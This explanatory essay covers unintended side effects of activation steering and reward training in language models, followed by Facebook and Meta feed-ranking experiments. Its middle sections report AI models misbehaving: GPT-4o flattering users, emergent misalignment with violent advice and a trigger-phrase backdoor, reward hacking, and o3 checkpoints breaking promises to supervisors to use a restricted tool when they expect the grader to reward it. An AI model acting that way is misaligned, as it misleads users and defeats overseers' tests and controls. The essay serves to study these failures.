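| Behavior tested | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
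| Reasoning | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Hallucination | target | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.9 (83%) | target |
| Honesty | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Social behavior | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Commonsense morality | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |

Most of these averages are small, and the ones for social behavior are uncertain. Each of those tests has about 110 prompts, so four or five changed verdicts can move a score by 4 points. The judge is also a language model, and its agreement with human judges is good but far from perfect. Reasoning barely changed, so testing only the general ability of the steered models would have missed the side effects of nearly all these interventions.

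The 2026 version is the first to separate harmful changes from beneficial ones. Across all the experiments, including some aimed at refusal, Siu and colleagues counted 515 harmful side effects, 343 beneficial ones and 132 cases of no change. The harmful ones made up 84% of the total squared size of the changes. The figures in the table imply a somewhat lower share for steering against hallucination and bias, roughly three-quarters to four-fifths. The imbalance is probably because developers have already trained these models to do well on such tests, so an arbitrary change can worsen results more than it can improve them.

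### Opposite shifts in politics

The averages don't show that steering against hallucination can also shift a model's political answers. When Siu and colleagues asked models to choose between left-leaning and right-leaning opinions, this steering moved the answers by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another, depending on the model. The conference abstract of *SteeringSafety* gives the extremes as 21% and 19%, so the exact sizes are in doubt, but both versions report shifts in opposite directions.

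These numbers are based on the probabilities each model assigned to the two options, regardless of what it wrote, because in the standard experiments Llama failed to give a valid answer to two-thirds of the political questions and Gemma to about a third. A large shift in those probabilities may not show up in ordinary conversation. Still, an operator who tested the political side effects on one model and assumed they would be the same on another could get even the direction wrong.

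Other results were just as hard to foresee. When Llama was steered to make fewer unsupported claims, PCA also reduced conflicts with a supplied text, while CAA increased them. In Qwen, reducing stereotyped answers sometimes made the model more willing to agree with toxic statements. The 2026 version also includes steering toward better moral judgment, which had almost no effect in Qwen but improved Llama's score by up to 21.2%. With ACE and CAA, this steering also led Llama to make more unsupported claims and show more of both kinds of bias, although intuition would suggest less bias.

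Side effects were weaker on another added set, 180 questions about long documents. No score changed by more than 6.1 points, or 11 questions, and the average change was close to zero. Siu and colleagues suggest that directions extracted from short prompts may apply less well to long ones. They do not claim to know what inside the models causes these patterns.

### The mixed record of conditional steering

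Siu and colleagues also tested whether conditional steering could limit the side effects. Their standard procedure filters out any setting that changes the model's next-token probabilities on everyday instructions by an average of more than 0.1 nats of KL divergence. They compared this procedure with steering without the filter and with conditional steering in place of the filter.

Removing the filter often more than doubled entanglement. Conditional steering brought entanglement back down and was generally more effective against hallucination than the standard procedure, with only slightly larger side effects. It did poorly against bias, and in some conditional experiments aimed at bias, the models also became much worse at detecting contradictions within a supplied text.

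Siu and colleagues think the gate opened too often because questions about bias resemble the everyday instructions they used to calibrate it. Their figures support this more for some models than others. They scored each gate by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. For stereotyped answers, three of Gemma's five gates scored 0.76, but all of Llama's scored at least 0.96. But a gate can score well in calibration and still fail in use. The bias questions are multiple-choice and most of the everyday instructions aren't, so a gate might respond to the format and open for every other multiple-choice test too.

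### Passing the usual checks and failing a harder one

The side effects an operator finds also depend on which inputs they test. Goyal and Daumé split "specificity", the degree to which steering changes only its target, into three parts. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps behaviors closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it keeps those related behaviors on different kinds of inputs.

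In one experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered four open models toward answering from a supplied passage even when it conflicts with the model's memory. For example, the passage might name a different author for a book than the one the model would give from memory. They wanted to preserve a related behavior, answering correctly from memory when there is no passage. For the robust test, they supplied an irrelevant or misleading passage and checked whether the model still gave the right answer.

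Steering worked, and the models stayed fluent, kept their general test scores and still answered well from memory. But they became substantially more likely to be misled by a distracting passage. This is unsurprising, since the training examples rewarded trusting the passage and included none where trusting it was a mistake. An operator who hadn't tested the models with distracting passages would have concluded that the intervention was precise.

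Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight checked general abilities, two at least partly checked related behaviors, and none checked whether related behaviors survived a change in the inputs. Steering for harmless purposes weakened models' refusals of harmful requests in their own experiments and in those of *Steering Externalities*.

The effects of steering also depend on whether the model has been fine-tuned. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against stereotypes in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to stereotypes. This difference did not show in overall scores. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning that they spread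 less evenly across the available dimensions. By the earlier calculation, fewer effective dimensions mean larger cosines and therefore more spillover. Even if this hypothesis is wrong, the result is a warning, since nearly every model the public uses is fine-tuned.

### Would smaller doses or better directions solve it?

These experiments arguably used crude vectors at high doses, but lower doses help with only part of the problem. The damage from crowding out other content grows faster than the effect on the target, so a moderate dose can avoid most of it, as Anthropic's safe range suggests. But in the linear picture, the target moves by α and another behavior moves by α(w·v). Halving α halves both, so the ratio of the spillover to the target's shift stays the same.

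The filter in SteeringSafety limits the dose in this way, and the political shifts happened with the filter on. The limit is also fairly loose. It allows 0.1 nats on the first token alone, on prompts the intervention isn't meant to affect, while the ideal push that doubled a 1% feature took only about 0.004 nats for the whole reply. A stricter limit might well reduce the side effects, but it would also rule out some of the more effective settings. Researchers have tried varying the dose during generation with a feedback controller, which at least avoids pushing harder than necessary.

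Choosing better directions is more promising. An operator who knows the direction w of a behavior worth protecting can remove its overlap with the steering vector v by steering along v − (v·w)w instead, where v and w both have length 1. The protected score then doesn't move. If the cosine between v and w is 0.3, the new vector keeps 91% of the old one's effect on the target, and a slightly larger α makes up the rest. Protecting 1,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would leave about 76% of the effect. A concept can also be erased exactly, so that no linear readout can recover it.

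Anthropic found that steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories of its main bias test, including by 17% for age, without lowering the model's accuracy on that test. The contrast between PCA and CAA in Llama likewise shows that side effects depend on the vector and don't always accompany a change in the target behavior.

But subtracting the overlap protects only the behaviors that the operator has listed, and only to the extent that w describes them correctly. Goyal and Daumé tested this reply fairly directly. One of their five methods makes the steering vector perpendicular to a direction for the related behavior, and they gave extra training examples of that behavior to the other four. The protection mostly held on ordinary inputs and failed on unfamiliar ones. They point out that an operator could add the unfamiliar inputs to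 the training data, but that the result may not carry over to other kinds of input. So the reply is right about any particular side effect that someone has found and measured, but it gives no assurance about the others.

### From small open models to frontier models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Siu and colleagues also tested Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and found similar patterns, with social behavior again among the most easily disturbed, but the details varied widely. When DIM was used to reduce bias, its ratio of effectiveness to entanglement was −2.75 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 at 3 billion and 6.88 at 7 billion. The negative ratio means that steering made bias worse. Because results can reverse within one model family over this range, exact figures from these models are not reliable estimates for a model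 many times larger.

Theory doesn't settle which way the difference would go. Larger models usually have wider activations, and quadrupling the width halves the typical cosine between random directions. But larger models probably also represent more concepts, which fills the extra room. Developers fine-tune commercial models heavily, which might increase spillover if the anisotropy hypothesis is right. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before answering, whereas Siu and colleagues required immediate answers of at most 64 tokens. Longer reasoning might lead a model to correct a steered mistake or to build on it.

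Anthropic's 2024 experiment is the only one here on a large commercial model. As in the other experiments, steering changed the targeted behavior but had unexpected side effects. The experiment covered 29 of millions of features and relied on multiple-choice tests, and the model is now more than two years old. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so only the companies that own closed models, and people they give access to, can run these tests on them.

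## How a narrow reward spreads through a trained model

Reward training changes a model's parameters, and the model uses those same parameters to answer every prompt. Rewarding a model for one habit in one setting can therefore change its answers in settings where it received no reward. Activation steering, by contrast, stops affecting the model as soon as the operator switches it off.

### What the reward objective asks for

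RLHF trains a model to earn a high average reward, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the model it started from.

To see what this asks for, let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, let π₀ be the model at the start, and let r(x, y) be the reward. Training tries to make the following as large as possible, averaged over prompts:

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The model that would do this perfectly is

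π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

which is the exponential tilt again, applied to one prompt at a time. To check this, solve the equation for r and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*.

The tilt is milder when β is larger. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no reply can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely. Suppose 1% of the original model's replies earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The share of rewarded replies in the ideal model is then about 7% with β = 0.5 and above 99% with β = 0.1.

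The ideal model π* also matches the old model on any prompt where every reply earns the same reward, because the factor e^(r/β) cancels against Z(x). So a reward that applies only when a user has chosen a certain personality for the chatbot should, in principle, change nothing for anyone else.

### Why training doesn't stop at the rewarded prompts

Real training changes the model's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the reward fastest. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training can't set the probabilities for each prompt separately.

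A linear model shows what follows. Suppose the log-odds that a reply contains a certain word are θ·φ(x), where θ is the list of parameters and φ(x) is a list of features of the prompt. A training step that pushes the word up on prompt x₁ adds ηφ(x₁) to θ, where η is a small number. On some other prompt x₂, the log-odds then change by

η φ(x₁)·φ(x₂).

This is the same kind of inner product that caused spillover in activation steering. Suppose the rewarded prompt has ten features of equal size. Nine appear in any friendly English chat, and the tenth marks the personality setting. Each step raises the log-odds by 10η on the rewarded prompt and by 9η on an ordinary one. If training makes a rare word ten times as common under the rewarded personality, the word becomes about eight times as common in ordinary chats.

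The KL penalty should resist this if the developer also applies it on ordinary prompts, but the penalty for a rare habit is tiny. When a word goes from appearing in one in 10,000 replies to two in 10,000, the divergence is about 0.00004 nats. By the formula above, the objective falls by only β times that amount, so the penalty does almost nothing to correct the habit.

A large network could in theory learn to keep the rewarded behavior separate, but there is some evidence that reinforcement learning makes simpler changes. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the largest component of the change in a model's weights recovers over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Such a component adds a term σuvᵀ to a weight matrix, where σ is a number and u and v are vectors. For an incoming activation h, the output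 shifts by σ(v·h)u. The input determines only the size and sign of this shift, which always lies along u, as if the developer had built in a steering vector. The finding is about reasoning, though, and habits of style may spread differently.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces one such spread in the company's own products. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of creatures asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the GPT-5.1 launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at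 the time.

The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which began each conversation with an instruction to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

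The instruction explains some of this, since a model told to be playful will use odd metaphors. To look for another cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

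OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But as creature mentions rose during training with the instruction, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The pattern is similar to the linear example, where the increases were tenfold and eightfold, and we would expect it if both settings share most of the features behind the word. The absolute increase was much smaller without the instruction because goblins were much rarer there to begin with.

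A rewarded tic can also spread through reused training data, which doesn't require any generalization between prompts. OpenAI uses some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given. A rewarded tic appears in more answers, some of these become training examples, and the next model learns the tic from them. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" turned out to be tics too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

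OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The instruction was a few words long, whereas finding the cause had taken about four months from the first check. It did not remove the habit from the model's parameters. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

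OpenAI's explanation is convincing but not conclusive. The company reports no comparison run trained without the Nerdy reward, which would be the cleanest test, and it says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. It also doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favored goblins.

### Habits that correlate with reward

A habit can spread even if the reward takes no account of it at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for some trait of a reply, such as whether it flatters the user. Let ω be the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that reply. After the step, the average trait score is the old average of ω × s. Since probabilities always add up to 1, the old average of ω is 1, so the change in the trait is

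average(ω × s) − average(ω) × average(s) = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. (If the trait score of a given reply can itself change during training, as it can for a score based on the model's activations, the equation has a second term.)

Suppose half of a model's replies are correct, and that 30% of the correct replies are flattering compared with 10% of the wrong ones. If a training step makes every correct reply 1.2 times as likely and every wrong one 0.8 times as likely, the share of flattering replies rises from 20% to 22% (0.18 + 0.04), even though the reward depends only on correctness. Animal breeders know this effect well. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also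 had floppy ears and spotted coats.

Soubki and colleagues first trained a simple table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. A trait that correlated positively with answer quality rose, and one that correlated negatively fell. Each entry has its own parameter, so nothing could spread from one prompt to another, and correlation alone was enough to shift the traits.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, with three runs at each rate. Afterwards they gave the models 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer.

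When the hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, changing them had almost no effect. At 50%, one run in three followed nearly every wrong hint, and at 75% and 90%, two in three did. A comparison model trained without hints got 99% of the questions right, so the task was well within the model's ability. Whether following hints is a hitchhiking trait is debatable, since copying a hint that is right 90% of the time earns reward. But the reward was correct in every case, and runs with the same reward and hint accuracy still came out very differently.

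The Price estimates closely matched the measured changes in both experiments. The equation is an identity for a fixed trait, so only sampling error could have made them differ. It shows which replies gained probability but not why, and Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism, not a forecast. It is still useful for monitoring, because a developer who can score a trait can track it at every checkpoint instead of discovering it in the finished model.

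### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Developers usually train a model on several rewards, and the effects of those rewards on an unmeasured habit can add up. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

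OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes to the training, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers.

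Simple addition can produce this result. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 0.2 points of total reward, and two separate changes each add 0.15 points to the flattering answer. With either change alone the honest answer still wins, by 0.05. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. A team that tests each change separately would approve both of them. (OpenAI hasn't published tests that isolate the contribution of each change, so this is an illustration of its theory and not evidence for it.)

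OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users. The A/B test was a particularly poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that the new reward used.

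On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The instruction was again a stopgap, but OpenAI could go back to a better set of parameters, which it couldn't do with GPT-5.5 and the goblins.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. These steps should catch another sycophantic model, but they would have helped less with the goblins, which looked harmless one at a time and didn't show up in any evaluation score.

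### When more reward makes answers worse

The feedback buttons are a proxy, a measure that stands in for what the developer wants. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when training optimizes a proxy too far. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, optimized answers against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

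The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If the operator generates n answers and picks the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score follows

d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning it follows d(a − b ln d), with different constants.

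With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the first curve peaks at a gold score of 1 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. Larger proxy models and more training data raised the peak. In the reinforcement learning runs, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model.

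Researchers later found a similar rise and fall in methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's choices between answers. Developers have also moved much of their reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, which don't need a learned proxy. That removes one source of error, but the arithmetic experiment with hints shows that a model can still learn an unwanted habit from a correct reward. When the check is a set of software tests, a model can also learn to cheat on them, which researchers call reward hacking.

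### From insecure code to bad advice

The most surprising case of spread came from supervised fine-tuning, without any reward. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. None of the examples were about ethics or people. *Nature* published a later version of the work in January 2026.

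The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a Japanese summary from the journal's publisher. On unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, versus 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. These questions were selected by the researchers, so the 20% isn't an estimate for everyday conversation. The researchers found the effect in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

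Control models fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code alone was not the cause. Models also stayed normal when they were trained on the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant, not only on the code itself. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers only with the trigger, so anyone testing it without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

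A popular explanation is that a language model has learned to write in the voices of many characters, or personas. A malicious assistant would write code with unannounced security holes, so training on such code makes the malicious persona more likely in every conversation. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, cite several studies in favor of this view. In the linear model above, a persona would be one of the features that nearly all prompts share.

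Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions. A model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning also helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They tried different learning schedules too, but found no strong examples of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. These results are consistent with personas being the mechanism but don't prove it, and Nature Asia reported in January 2026 that it was still unclear how the behavior spreads between tasks.

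The security-class control suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction to produce the bad behavior, such as "write insecure code", and then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. This plausibly works because, in supervised fine-tuning, the push on a behavior's log-odds is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that behavior. If the model writes insecure code 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it, the instruction cuts the initial push from 0.99 to 0.10. The model also has less to learn about what sort of assistant it is, because following a request is normal behavior.

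*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this method and concludes that it helps only partly and can still lead to undesirable generalization. The method also requires the developer to know which bad behavior the training encourages in order to ask for it, and nobody at OpenAI knew about the goblins.

### Learning what the grader wants

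Reward training can also teach a model to work out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward, and then produce it. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high score and one that aims to do what its developers intended behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

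The researchers separated the two by changing what models believe. They wrote synthetic documents in the style of news articles and textbooks, and fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. If the grader's preference drives the model's behavior, each copy should lean toward what it believes the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't have worked as well, because capable models often recognize such a statement as a test.

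They applied this to several checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
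|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure is based on about 300 samples, so the change between checkpoints is far too large to be noise. The late model looks very honest in the right-hand condition, and it would have scored well on a safety test run only under that condition.

The pattern was weaker but similar for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers trended upward during training. The preference changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, so the models weren't just becoming more obedient in general.

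Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to the grader. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack shifted an average of 86 points toward the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, adds that a second model, Kimi K2.5, shifted far less after similar training, which matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

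These results come from a single training run and don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. Fine-tuning on thousands of strange documents may also have effects of its own. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they drew attention to honesty. But the main worry, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is about how developers normally correct bad behavior, which is by training against it. A reward-seeking model can respond by learning that the grader penalizes this behavior in this setting, and go on misbehaving where it expects no penalty.

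### Why varied training may favor general strategies

Training on a wider variety of tasks should discourage odd habits that rely on narrow shortcuts, because a shortcut that works in one task should fail in another. However, *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a simple mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

The basic reason is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer divides one unit of training equally among N environments. A habit that is useful in only one environment gets 1/N units of practice. A general strategy gets the same 1/N directly, plus some benefit from practice in each of the other environments. If a fifth of that practice carries over, the total is

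(1 + 0.2(N − 1)) / N.

With one environment, the habit and the general strategy get equal practice. With 10 environments, the general strategy gets 2.8 times as much practice as the habit, and with 100, about 21 times as much.

The essay simulates a fuller version of this idea. In its simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments were varied enough, and the rarer it was at the start, the more variety it needed. This requires that thinking about the reward gives the model an advantage on average, and that this skill carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay describes the simulation as a toy model with unrealistic assumptions, such as that every answer is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeking model do it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026),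 by Teun van der Weij and coauthors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework offers a way to test such arguments with measurements.

Readers of *Physics of RL* fairly objected that arithmetic probably also transfers well between environments, and nobody minds if a model learns arithmetic. Varied training favors any general method, so reward-seeking has to compete with honest methods that are just as general. The hypothesis matters in practice because training is already very varied. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that current reinforcement learning uses around a million environments and, on balance, now takes more computing than the initial training on text.

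### Good habits spread too

The same generalization can also help the developer. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI wrote realistic conversations that test 15 good traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mixture with this data and compared the resulting model with one trained on the normal mixture alone, using the same amount of compute.

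The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, the extra 5% contained only conversations about health. That model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. The version trained on all subjects also held up better when the researchers later fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice.

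This is the best evidence so far that a developer can improve a model's behavior well beyond the training examples. But the developer still doesn't control the model's behavior as a whole, because scores on three of the 53 evaluations got significantly worse and the method gave no advance indication of which ones would. Good traits also don't reliably occur together. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation of only about 0.1 between one alignment evaluation and another, so a good score on one weakly predicted good scores on the others.

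OpenAI hasn't released its training data, but Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own data. They reproduced the core results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B and got much weaker results on other models, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. They suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models have less room to improve.

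## What experiments on feeds show about effects on people

Companies usually change a feed's ranking to affect something else, such as their users' well-being or how people treat one another. They can quickly see whether users are getting different posts, but it is much harder to find out whether the users themselves have changed. Several large experiments now give some evidence on this.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

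In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favor posts that start conversations. Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher in the feed. It would also rank posts from friends and family above those from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other. He expected users to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

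The company had another motive, according to internal documents described in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site. The formula that made a reshare worth up to 30 likes also gave 30 points to a "significant" comment, but only 5 to an emoji reaction or a reshare without text. It then multiplied these points by an amount that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. CNN Business reported that Facebook built the first version in just over a month.

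A comment earned these points whether or not it was friendly. A popular post by the online publisher BuzzFeed, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments were worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

Facebook's target metrics mostly moved as it had hoped. Time on the site fell, as predicted, but comments declined more slowly and daily user numbers mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had become worse, and its data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects" in politics and news.

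Those side effects came partly from the people who write posts. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. A Polish political party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

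This evidence is suggestive but weak. BuzzFeed had a reason to dislike the new ranking because it lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. A party that runs negative posts also has a reason to blame an algorithm. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period followed clashes over Catalan independence, which would have angered people under any ranking.

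Facebook disputed the larger charge. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that a team worked on limiting the damage. A spokeswoman told CNN Business that the new ranking was not a "sea change" and that Facebook had researched and tested it. These statements could all be true even if the change made political posts nastier.

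Facebook also had a partial remedy that it chose not to use everywhere. Its ranker boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests on health and civic posts, reducing this boost reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it to other subjects if that meant a significant loss of interactions. So some of the remaining harm may reflect the company's priorities rather than an inability to control the feed.

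X may have a similar problem today. Its algorithm favors posts that conflict with users' values, according to research described in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026). This may be because people reply to posts they dislike.

### Large changes in exposure during the 2020 election

Facebook's 2018 change had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of what followed would have happened anyway. For the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on randomized experiments.

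In one of them, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that some of them spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, disagreement over issues or affective polarization (hostility toward the opposing party).

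Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the popular theory that echo chambers polarize people in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. In an experiment with 23,377 participants, they demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a treated user's politics for about three months. On a typical day, treated users saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. More of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning than to sources with opposing politics.

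None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The experiment could detect a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result.

A more likely reason is that politics takes up little of most people's feeds. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median US user saw. At 267 posts a day, that is about 18, of which perhaps 10 come from like-minded sources. Cutting those by a third removes only three or four posts a day, and people also hear about politics from television, friends and other sites. Treated users also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

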